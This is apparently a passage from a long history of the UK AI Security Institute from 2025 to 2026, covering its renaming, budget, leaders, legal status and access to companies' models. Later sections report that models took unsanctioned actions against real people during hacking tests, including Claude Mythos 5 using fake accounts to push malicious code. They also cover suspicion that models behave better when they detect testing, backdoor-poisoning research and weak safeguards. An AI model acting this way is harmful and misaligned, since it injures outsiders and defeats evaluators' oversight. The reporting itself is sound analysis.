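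The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* described the team's larger plans for tests with realistic audio, video and images, and for checks on consumer apps built from the companies' models. Images of child sexual abuse had been prominent in the February press release, but in May the Institute still called the subject an "emerging area" that it was exploring. It published its approach to the subject in December. A method for measuring how much AI helps with fraud and cybercrime followed in early 2026, about a year after the change of name.

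Kyle had said that Britain could not publicly discuss its tests of models from around the world, but in July 2026 the Institute published results on the hacking abilities of several Chinese models, including a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the Americans.

### Why the government changed the name

Ian Hogarth, still the Institute's chair, presented the new name as a label for existing work, saying in the press release that the focus had been on security "from the start". Intelligence and national security officials had indeed sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, and the founding paper had put both "safety and security" in scope. The Institute's description of its mission also changed very little. In October 2024, its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the aim as giving governments an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI. Two years later, its *About*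 page described the aim as giving them a scientific understanding of the risks.

Hogarth's account describes most of the research well but leaves out the exclusion of bias. It also fits poorly with the view of Adam Beaumont, who became director later in 2025 and wrote that the Institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit". Beaumont had not been at the Institute before the renaming, and a new director has reason to praise the current direction, but he evidently thought the remit had changed.

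Critics saw a retreat from protecting the public. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the Institute's scope. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* also quotes his argument that Britain still needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. Birtwistle was right about bias, and probably about inequality too. But the Institute went on to study jobs, and the environment had not been among its testing priorities in 2023. Some of the disagreement predated the new name. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the AI Safety Institute was failing to provide proper assurance that AI was safe, and called for more testing of AI in the specific settings where people use it.

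Birtwistle also warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI, and pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. The argument was awkward for Kyle, who had voiced a similar fear when he compared AI to genetically modified crops. A discriminatory benefits or policing system seems at least as likely to cause a backlash as a laboratory's warning about bioweapons.

Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the move a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics and worried that the government would leave decisions about training data to the big internet companies. The founding paper had suggested developing ways to check training data for bias. The 2025 agenda includes research on removing dangerous knowledge from training data, but not on ways to check the data for bias.

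Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, was concerned about the military's use of advanced models and did not mention bias. Attackers can manipulate these models, which may also leak sensitive data from their training. She welcomed signs that the UK institute might investigate these weaknesses, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would make the models look ready when they were not. She wanted evaluators with no industry partnerships.

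The Institute later did some of the research she wanted, working with the companies. It joined Anthropic, for example, in running what Beaumont called the largest study so far of "backdoor" poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to make a model misbehave later. Her fear of false reassurance was also reasonable, given how much Kyle had told MPs the tests could do.

Some early criticism went too far because of what the press release left out. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) wrote for Fortune that the Institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok" and was no longer watching for risks to society. Kyle's speech contradicted the first point, and the Institute's later research contradicted both. But Meyer had asked the government who would now monitor bias and received no answer before publication. Kyle did not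 answer that question until his letter to Onwurah ten days later.

Others cared less about the name. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compared worrying only about misuse to checking an aeroplane's pilot and ignoring the plane. It accepted the word "security" as long as an institute studied both misuse and the AI systems themselves. The British institute meets that condition, since it researches alignment and control. Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, complained that the Institute was still too interested in risk, and would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that helped people adopt the technology.

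Meyer attributed the change mainly to politics in Washington. On 11 February, three days before Kyle's speech, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The British government said it declined because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Meyer thought Britain was falling into "lockstep" with Donald Trump, and Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, later reached much the same conclusion.

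The timing supports them, and so does Kyle's choice of what to exclude. Freedom of speech had not been a priority for the Institute, so the obvious reason to rule it out was to reassure someone who suspected it had been. Trump's executive order on AI that January had demanded systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In November 2025, Rachovitsa also reported that Britain and the United States had together proposed renaming the international network of AI safety institutes, and that the other members had refused. A month later Beaumont announced that it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which also dropped "safety" from its name.

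But Meyer and Rachovitsa cite no request from Washington, and the British institute changed its name about four months before the American one did. A joint team with the Home Office also takes longer to arrange than the three days that followed the Paris summit, although ministers had known since November who would be president. The Institute's research does not look like an attempt to please Vance either. In May 2025 the Institute was still calling itself the largest government team working on "AI safety and security". According to Rachovitsa, it also helped lead two of the international network's joint testing exercises in which the Americans did not take part.

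Politics in Washington therefore probably explain the timing and wording of the announcement better than they explain what the Institute did afterwards. Kyle also had domestic reasons for the change. He said in Munich that businesses would only use AI they could trust. Work on fraud and child abuse was easier to explain to voters than research on deceptive AI. It also gave a second large department, the Home Office, a stake in the Institute, which was useful because the Institute was small and a minister could close it without a vote.

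### Whether anyone left over it

Nobody appears to have resigned publicly over the renaming. Chris Summerfield had joined to lead the research on AI's effects on society, so he would have had more reason to resign than most, but he was still a research director in late 2026. Hogarth was still chair then.

Irving stayed for more than a year after the change. In his farewell post he gave family reasons for leaving, said he was moving back to the San Francisco area to start a non-profit for alignment research, and called the Institute his favourite job to date. He planned to keep advising it. He wrote that the room for useful action in government "seemed to have contracted" for a time before expanding again. That could refer to the period around Munich and Paris, but he did not say so. He also thought bureaucratic obstacles at the Institute had in many ways shrunk.

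Less senior researchers may have left quietly, particularly any who had hoped to work on bias. But open opposition would probably have reached the press, as it did at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI. After Kyle threatened that institute's funding unless it did more defence work, BusinessCloud reported a whistleblowing complaint and the chief executive's departure.

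## Budget, legislation, leaders and a new department, March 2025 to December 2026

Kyle changed the Institute's name and remit in a speech, and a later minister could change them again just as easily. He had promised a law that would make this harder, but by December 2026 the government had not introduced one. The Institute did get a budget to 2030 and a new director, and it moved to the Cabinet Office.

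### The budget to 2030

In June 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, held a Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. DSIT received £2 billion to carry out Matt Clifford's action plan, and £240 million of that was for the Institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The £240 million had to last four years, an average of £60 million a year, compared with the £66 million the Institute had in 2025. In October, DSIT (2025) published annual figures as part of its research plans. The last two columns of the table adjust them for inflation of 2 per cent a year, the Bank of England's target, because the department did not give a rate.

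| Financial year | Planned budget | In 2025–26 prices | Real change since 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | £66 million | £66.0 million | – |
| 2026–27 | £60 million | £58.8 million | −11% |
| 2027–28 | £60 million | £57.7 million | −13% |
| 2028–29 | £60 million | £56.5 million | −14% |
| 2029–30 | £60 million | £55.4 million | −16% |

In cash terms, the plan cut the Institute's budget by £6 million, or 9 per cent, in April 2026 and then froze it. By 2029–30 the Institute could buy about 16 per cent less than in 2025–26, or 19 per cent less if inflation ran at 3 per cent. Over the four years it would have about £36 million less, in 2025–26 prices, than if its budget had kept up with inflation. The effect on hiring could be worse, since pay for AI researchers may well rise faster than prices in general.

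DSIT said in a footnote that the money was for "planned activity to maintain current operations". But the government had accepted Clifford's recommendation to continue supporting and expanding the Institute, and had presented the £240 million as part of the cost of carrying out his plan in full. DSIT did not explain how the Institute would maintain its operations with less money, though some of the 2025–26 budget may have been for one-off costs.

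Other research bodies did better. DSIT's overall research budget was due to grow in real terms, and ARIA's was to more than double, from £184 million to £400 million. Of the nine organisations and programmes the department listed, only the Institute and Britain's contribution to European Union programmes would receive less in 2029–30 than in 2025–26. The drop in the EU contribution was partly due to an old guarantee scheme ending.

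The plan gave the Institute more certainty than it had ever had. Sunak's conditional funding pledge had named no annual sum, whereas Labour's plan gave one for every year to March 2030. If the original £100 million was split evenly over two years, Labour was offering £10 million a year more in cash than Sunak had. But DSIT called Labour's figures a guide and kept the right to move money between years and to "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected".

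A year later, the new chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the Institute, equal to half the four-year plan, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October. How many years the money covers is unclear. If the Treasury spreads it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the Institute will have £100 million a year, and its budget in 2029–30 will be about 40 per cent higher than in 2025–26 after inflation.

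The Treasury expected the Institute to take on more work with the money, developing technical standards as well as testing models. In the same package, Healey gave £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The Institute's work is different, as it checks whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen, but the two organisations may compete for the few people who understand both AI and biology.

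*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) warned that the Institute could overstretch its technical staff and advised it not to become a research funder. The Institute was already funding research, including through 60 alignment grants announced in February 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wanted it instead to help build a British industry of independent AI testers, by developing Inspect into a common standard and helping the government decide what to require from the firms it hires. They acknowledged that ministers would first have to widen the Institute's remit.

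### New jobs for familiar people

The Institute had three directors between August 2025 and August 2026, and its chief technology officer and chief scientist both left their posts soon afterwards.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Oliver Ilott leaves the director's post to become DSIT's interim director general for AI |
| August 2025 | Jade Leung becomes the prime minister's AI adviser and remains chief technology officer |
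| Autumn 2025 | Adam Beaumont arrives from GCHQ as interim director |
| March 2026 | Henry de Zoete joins DSIT as a part-time adviser |
| August 2026 | De Zoete becomes director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer; Beaumont returns to GCHQ |
| August 2026 | Ilott takes charge of the new AI Taskforce |
| End of September 2026 | Leung gives up both full-time jobs and becomes vice-chair |
| By mid-October 2026 | Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, has left |

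After his promotion, Ilott, the Institute's founding director, was still responsible for it, one level up. According to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*, his new job covered both the Institute and "AI opportunities", the department's work on spreading the technology and its benefits. He had also worked on Brexit and the government's response to Covid-19, so he had plenty of experience of urgent projects that mattered to a prime minister.

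His replacement, Beaumont, was the only outsider among the new leaders. He had been GCHQ's chief AI officer and had worked in government since 2007. A few months after the change of name, Transformer reasonably predicted that his appointment would strengthen the Institute's ties with the intelligence agencies and "cement" its focus on national security. While he was in charge, the Institute also published its large study of persuasion and awarded the alignment grants, which an intelligence agency would not have needed it to do. His background may have had more influence on the Institute's unpublished work.

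Beaumont told Transformer that he wanted the Institute to be "a lasting authority on AI security" for decades to come, but he was only an interim director and stayed for less than a year. The Institute therefore had no permanent director when Starmer resigned, or when Burnham succeeded him as prime minister and abolished its parent department. Its work does not seem to have suffered, perhaps because Ilott, Leung and Burnikell had all been there for years.

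De Zoete's return began in March 2026, when DSIT hired him to attract investment and help British technology companies grow. He was also expected to have a say in AI policy. Trendall asked the department about his hours and pay, whether it had advertised the job and whether it had considered anyone else. DSIT said only that the appointment had followed the civil service's recruitment rules. Josh Simons, a Labour MP who had recently been a minister, welcomed the appointment, which suggests that de Zoete's years with Michael Gove and Vote Leave did not bother everyone in the party.

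In August he became the Institute's director. He had helped to set it up as Sunak's adviser, and he knew his new department from his time as a non-executive director of the Cabinet Office from 2020 to 2024. His experience was in politics and business rather than AI research. He had founded a company that helped people save money on household bills and had invested in more than a hundred start-ups, which could create conflicts of interest if any of them build AI models or sell services to companies that do. Ian Hogarth agreed to sell such holdings when he became chair in 2023.

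Burnikell had been with the Institute since it was the Taskforce, although UKTN reported that he would "join" it in August and had most recently worked for DSIT. Everyone at the Institute worked for DSIT until July 2026. His previous job, according to *Nate Burnikell*, was deputy director of the research unit, so de Zoete had a deputy who already knew the teams and their research. Burnikell had entered the civil service through an internship for students from poorer backgrounds and had worked on the scheme that found homes for Ukrainian refugees.

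When Leung stepped back, she kept ties to both the Institute, as vice-chair, and the prime minister's office, as security adviser to the new AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office promised to appoint a new prime ministerial adviser on AI "in due course". Its announcement did not mention the Institute's chair, but Hogarth still held that post in late 2026, having served under three prime ministers from two parties.

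By the autumn of 2026, the Institute's chair, vice-chair, director and chief strategy officer had all worked on it, or on the Taskforce before it, under Sunak. So had Ilott, who was running the AI Taskforce. Two Labour prime ministers had kept these people, promoted them or, in de Zoete's case, brought them back. This is stronger evidence of continuity than the survival of the name or the office would be. But ministers who want someone who understands both Whitehall and frontier AI keep choosing from the same small group, and may hear fewer new ideas as a result.

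The scientific leadership changed more, with Irving gone and Leung no longer running the technical work. The job of chief research officer was advertised in June, but it is unclear whether anyone had taken it by December. Neither of the two "directors" who signed the Institute's letter to the prime minister in November, de Zoete and Burnikell, had made his career as an AI researcher.

### The end of DSIT

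Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and two days later announced a reorganisation of government that divided DSIT's work among three departments. Science and innovation went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Government Digital Service, which runs the state's main websites and apps, went to the culture department along with telecoms and online safety. The Cabinet Office got AI strategy, the use of AI in public services, and the Institute.

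Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combined Downing Street with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister most directly. The new office included an AI Taskforce to direct the government's overall AI strategy. On 10 August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott would run the taskforce.

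The UK government says the new AI Taskforce's purpose is to make the most of AI for growth, prosperity and public services. It is not a revival of the old Taskforce, but its jobs are much the same as the ones the old Taskforce lost when it became the Institute. Promoting AI and testing it now happen side by side at the centre of government, and the official in charge of promoting AI spent two years building the Institute.

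The government justified abolishing DSIT by arguing that technology is not a separate sector of the economy, so the departments that can use it best should be responsible for it. It also argued that the centre of government should handle a prime minister's highest priorities, including AI. A prime minister can also settle arguments between departments more easily than a science secretary can, which matters to the Institute because its work involves the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence, the intelligence agencies and the Foreign Office.

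But the government said much more about AI's benefits than its dangers when it explained the move, and Burnham does not seem to have taken office with a strong interest in AI safety. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, noted that Burnham had admitted he needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI at all. In November, according to The Straits Times, Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since July. The Institute may have ended up close to the prime minister mainly because he wanted to get more out of AI, and then become important to him because of events that autumn.

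The Institute for Government thought the reorganisation was a mistake. Dunlop argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the department had been a rare example of a well-planned merger and had only just recovered from the disruption of its creation. She wrote that breaking it up meant new computer systems, pay negotiations and months of distraction, and that such changes could cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity. She also argued that if Burnham thought DSIT was too weak, he could have given it more support.

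Her main concern about AI was coordination. DSIT could consider AI together with other new technologies and the government's digital services. Under the new arrangement, the AI minister's responsibilities are split between two departments, and neither has the Government Digital Service, which includes the government's own team of AI developers. That service had struggled to modernise government when it was part of the Cabinet Office, so she doubted that a move to the centre would do much to get public services using AI.

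Most of this criticism applies less to the Institute than to the rest of DSIT's AI work. The Institute does not need the Government Digital Service to test a model for dangerous abilities, and it moved as a single unit with its own managers. But it negotiated its unusual pay and recruitment arrangements through DSIT, so it could suffer if the Cabinet Office is slower or stricter. Dunlop's warning about uncertainty also applies, because many of the Institute's researchers could easily find work elsewhere.

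There is little sign so far that the move disrupted the Institute. In October Narayan said that it had more than a hundred technical experts, the same figure it had given in June, though the figure is too rough to rule out some departures. Nobody has publicly blamed the reorganisation for a resignation. The Institute went on publishing research and took on the work on standards. At the end of November, four months after Burnham had announced DSIT's abolition, the Institute's website still described it as part of that department, perhaps because nobody had updated the page or because the staff's daily work had changed little.

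The move may still have drawbacks that take longer to appear. The Cabinet Office contains many units that a prime minister set up or adopted, and their importance tends to depend on that prime minister's interest. DSIT's ministers needed the Institute to succeed because it was one of the best-known things their department did. A future prime minister with other priorities might give the Institute much less attention.

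### The directors' letter

The clearest benefit of the move so far came on 30 November 2026, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He read aloud parts of a four-page letter he had received from de Zoete and Burnikell the day before, said he would publish it that afternoon and told the MPs to treat the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI".

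Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who asked him about AI, published a transcript. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces passages in which the directors told the prime minister that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They believed, again with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

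Burnham put it more strongly. In Byrne's transcript, he says that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" and speaks of a "dangerous tipping point". The Straits Times attributed the first statement to the letter, but in the transcript it follows the quotation from the letter and is Burnham's own summary. The difference matters because the Institute's reputation depends on being careful about evidence, and a prime minister who quotes its advice can make that advice sound more certain than it is.

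The Institute wrote to the prime minister, Burnham, on a Sunday, and he quoted the letter to Parliament the next day, a response few government research teams could get. The letter also dealt with loss of control, the danger that the government had left out of its press release when it renamed the Institute in February 2025. Burnham credited Sunak with setting up the Institute, which he called "a global asset". Kyle had praised Sunak for the same thing two years earlier.

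According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham then gave the Institute more to do. It would publish proposals for international standards before the G20 group of large economies next met, in Miami. It would also offer its expertise to other countries and help AI companies with independent evaluations. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. None of this gave the Institute new legal powers.

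### The promised law

Labour had been promising those powers, or similar ones, since before it took office. In 2024 Kyle criticised the system of voluntary codes for AI companies. He said Labour would "legislate to require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data", in remarks later quoted in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. Labour's manifesto that summer promised to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models.

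The government repeated the commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, on 17 July 2024. Nine days later, Kyle gave more detail in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). The law would apply to a small number of developers and would not create new rules for people who only used AI. It would also give the Institute a statutory footing, with "a permanent remit to enhance the safety of AI". He promised to consult on the proposals "shortly".

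Ministers' plan therefore combined two independent changes. The first was to turn companies' promises, such as those made at Bletchley and Seoul, into legal obligations. In November 2024, a minister told the House of Lords that there would be "new, binding requirements" on the handful of companies building the most advanced models (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

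The planned bill would also make the Institute an arm's-length body. Kyle said this would give it "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", according to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described the same two changes.

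Parliament could pass either part without the other. A law that forced companies to cooperate could leave the Institute inside a department, while an independent Institute with no powers over companies would still have to ask them for their models, and they could refuse. A permanent remit would make it harder for a minister to drop a subject in a speech, as Kyle later did with bias, but only if Parliament worded the remit precisely enough to include that subject.

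The obligations on companies were also going to be fairly light. In December 2024 Kyle told MPs that the law would not impose stricter conditions on safety testing than the voluntary agreements did (Hersey, 2024, *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law*). This was meant to reassure the industry, but it made the law difficult to draft. The Bletchley text recorded a "shared ambition" rather than a duty, so to make it binding someone would have had to decide what the companies had promised. The government also does not seem to have been planning an inspectorate. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, its reply to the Commons science committee's report of May 2024 described statutory footing as a way to strengthen the Institute's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers.

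The bill's timetable soon began to slip. In November 2024 Tech Monitor reported that Kyle would present the bill in the current session of Parliament, which usually means within about a year. The Financial Times, reporting the same speech, gave the deadline as the end of the current parliament, which could last until 2029. In its reply to the science committee, the government was still promising a consultation "shortly", but none appears to have followed. Kyle left the department in September 2025, and PoliticsHome was still calling for the bill that month.

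On 13 May 2026 Starmer's government set out its next programme in *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). It included bills on the police, the health service, the courts, water and railways, and several on digital subjects such as cybersecurity and digital identity. Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* that there was no separate AI bill. Nearly two years after the first King's Speech, the promised AI legislation was no longer in the government's plans.

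Ministers have not given one clear reason for the delay, but several probably contributed. Kyle thought the voluntary code was working, which made a law that repeated it less urgent. He also feared over-regulation and wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. After Trump returned to the White House, a British law aimed at a handful of mostly American companies would have risked a dispute with Washington, which the government was trying to avoid. The Institute's success may also have contributed, because it kept getting models to test and ministers could point to its work as a reason not to hurry.

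By the autumn of 2026 that argument had become harder to make, because AI agents had broken into government systems abroad and the White House had interrupted the Institute's access to new models. Narayan still resisted legislation, telling the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (quoted in Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train the most advanced language models there.

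Breese also quoted John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, as saying that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on other people's work without a licence may have to pay damages but is unlikely to have committed a crime. Narayan's argument also has a more basic problem, because the Institute's most important work is on models that American companies build in the United States, and a British ban on building such models would not make them safer for British users.

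About two weeks later, in his speech at Imperial College, Narayan said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. This was more open to new laws than his remark at the conference, though he made no specific commitment.

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs chaired by Byrne, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety. The committee praised the Institute but found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It identified ten gaps, including no legal right to see models, no compulsory reporting when something goes wrong and no power to stop a release. It also pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not settle what happens when the Institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

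Burnham replied at the end of the month by proposing an international agreement, which he called the Manchester Compact and hoped to conclude while Britain led the G20 in 2027. He set out four principles: people must be able to control AI systems and intervene when they go wrong, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should be used for good. He told Byrne that the experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. That would give them much closer access to the models than the Institute's testers usually get, but the companies would have to agree unless governments required it by law.

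The government did have one relevant bill in progress, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen the rules for essential services such as energy and water, extend them to data centres and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. It might limit the damage when someone uses AI to attack a hospital. As the Prime Minister's Office described it, though, the bill dealt with the organisations that need protecting, not with the Institute's legal status or the duties of AI developers.

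Khan objected on 1 December that "principles are not laws" and said Labour was still refusing to commit to new legislation. Burnham had accepted that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, but he had not said when, or whether, he would bring forward the law his party had promised in 2024. He had also just moved the Institute closer to himself, which made the government's actions harder to reconcile with the plan to make it an arm's-length body, further from ministers, as Kyle had wanted.

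## Access to the companies' models, 2025 and 2026

For most of 2025 and 2026, the leading companies let the Institute test their models before release, and two let its testers see how their safeguards worked. Cooperation faltered in September 2026, when Anthropic released a powerful model without first giving it to the Institute, and the White House asked American companies to let US officials test new models before the British did.

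### Why a company would agree

Few private firms can match the Institute's testing, because its security-cleared staff can draw on secret government knowledge about weapons. But companies can also use other testers. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, name Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among Google DeepMind's outside experts. The American government can also supply security-cleared testers to companies in California, which makes the British offer less distinctive.

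A company that gets the findings before it releases a model can fix a fault more cheaply than after the launch, when it might have to withdraw the product. It can also tell the public that a government body has examined the model.

The Institute also does research with the companies. Isaac and Larter, who work at Google DeepMind, wrote that the company would share proprietary models, data and ideas with the Institute, and that the two would publish together. They named three subjects:

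- monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out as it works through a problem, to see how it reaches its answers
- "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows its instructions correctly but still behaves in ways that are bad for people's wellbeing
- simulating real work tasks to help predict AI's long-term effects on jobs.

Only the monitoring work is closely related to security in the usual sense. A leading company still wanted the Institute's help with questions about society ten months after the renaming.

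Commercial interests matter too. The companies want British customers, data centres and goodwill, and the government wants their investment. The 2025 written agreements covered all of these but gave much less space to testing.

### Three agreements

Between February and December 2025, ministers signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three leading companies. The memorandums record what the two sides intend to do, and all three state that they are voluntary and not legally binding.

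| Company | Date | Signed for Britain by | Access to models | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed 13 February 2025 | Peter Kyle | No access clause; research with the Institute will "continue" | No end date |
| OpenAI | Signed 21 July 2025 | Peter Kyle | No access clause; a new programme for sharing technical information is possible | No end date |
| Google DeepMind | Published 11 December 2025 | Liz Kendall | "Priority technical access" for the Institute | 36 months |

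The government announced the Anthropic agreement in the same press release as the Institute's new name, but credited the agreement to the new Sovereign AI unit. It said the agreement was meant to improve public services and help scientists make discoveries. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) treats the company's partnership with the Institute as already existing. In 2024, Anthropic had given the Institute a model before its release without any such memorandum.

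Ministers described the OpenAI agreement in firmer terms than its text used. On the day of signing, they announced in the UK government press release *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* that OpenAI would share more technical information with the Institute. But the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) says that the collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing such information. At the Bletchley summit, ministers had also claimed more than the companies had signed.

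Of the three agreements, only Google DeepMind's includes a promise about models. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) commits the company to giving the Institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". It does not specify that this access will come before release, and "priority" is vague, as it was in Sunak's announcement of June 2023. The company also agreed to exchange information about signs that AI progress was speeding up, the subject of the directors' letter to Burnham a year later.

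Google LLC, based in Mountain View, California, signed the agreement for the company, even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. DeepMind's British base may therefore not protect its cooperation with the Institute from American pressure. The British secretary of state for science signed "on behalf of the Crown". The secretary's department closed about seven months into the 36-month term, but the Cabinet Office presumably took over the agreement along with the Institute.

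The memoranda probably matter less to the testers than any binding contracts with the companies. All three memoranda leave such agreements unaffected, and in late 2023 the companies and the government were negotiating detailed contracts on trade secrets and security. Those contracts do not appear to be public, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company that withholds a model is breaching one.

Other companies have made similar arrangements. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with both the Institute and its American counterpart to test the company's frontier models and assess their safeguards. Signing with both governments at once may be the safest course for an American company, since it avoids favouring either one.

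### What the testers found

The work on safeguards in 2025 is the best evidence that cooperation improved models. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute complained about how little testers could see. By September 2025, AISI credited Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of how their safeguards worked.

With this kind of access, testers can learn how a filter works and aim at its likely weak points, and the company can find out which part failed. Testers who see only a refusal have to guess whether it came from the model or a separate filter, and then try one trick after another. The access may help explain how the Institute found so many weaknesses in the two companies' protections against biological misuse that year.

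Both companies published accounts of how British and American testers helped them find and fix weaknesses. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Whittaker's law-firm summary, describes the arrangements as voluntary. A company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product, so the companies' accounts are fairly good evidence that the tests led to changes. They are weaker evidence of how safe the models were, because the companies chose which problems to describe.

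On 4 August 2026 the Institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that the Institute had changed its testing procedures in response and saw "a shift in the risk landscape". In most of its early tests, the Institute had checked whether a model would help a person do harm, but in these cases nobody had asked the models to harm outsiders.

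XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the Institute agreed that it was the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models could tell when they were being tested.

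The dispute affects how much any of these tests can prove. If better training explains the newer models' good behaviour, they should behave better in ordinary use too. If they were reacting to the test, the good behaviour may disappear once customers use them, and a clean result would be falsely reassuring. A company has an obvious interest in crediting better training. An outside tester that has used the same models can challenge that explanation, which may be worth as much to the public as finding another jailbreak.

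The episode also gave the companies and the American government a reason to be wary, because the Institute was meant to reduce the risk from AI and had run tests in which models acted against people outside it. The Institute made the problem public and changed its methods. The White House restricted access the following month, but no American official is known to have mentioned the episode at the time.

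The third example is OpenAI's Astra. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the Institute tested the model in the same week that OpenAI released it, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI rated the model's hacking abilities "critical". If most of the testing took place that week, OpenAI had only days to act on anything the Institute found, though the Institute may have had earlier versions.

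### A model that did not arrive

The US government had been taking more control of new models since the early summer. In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, called it the first request of its kind before a launch. Over the summer, the administration also temporarily banned exports of an earlier generation of Anthropic's Mythos model because officials feared that users could get round its safeguards. In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed a CNBC report that the government had to approve which organisations got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The White House called the scheme voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

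Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, at the beginning of September. On 9 September, Jones reported that the company had shown it only to American testing organisations, and that this was the first time it had bypassed the Institute. Kelly (2026) reported the same thing that day in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The two articles may not be independent, since Jones credited the story to the Financial Times.

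Public statements support the report, however. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the American government to expand access to others, including partners abroad. According to Stan, the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that the Institute did not have the model. The Cabinet Office said only that the Institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", which could be true whether or not the Institute had seen Mythos 5.1.

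### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity and was one of the two offices that had approached OpenAI in June. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes Politico's report to a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, but nobody in either government appears to have confirmed it by name.

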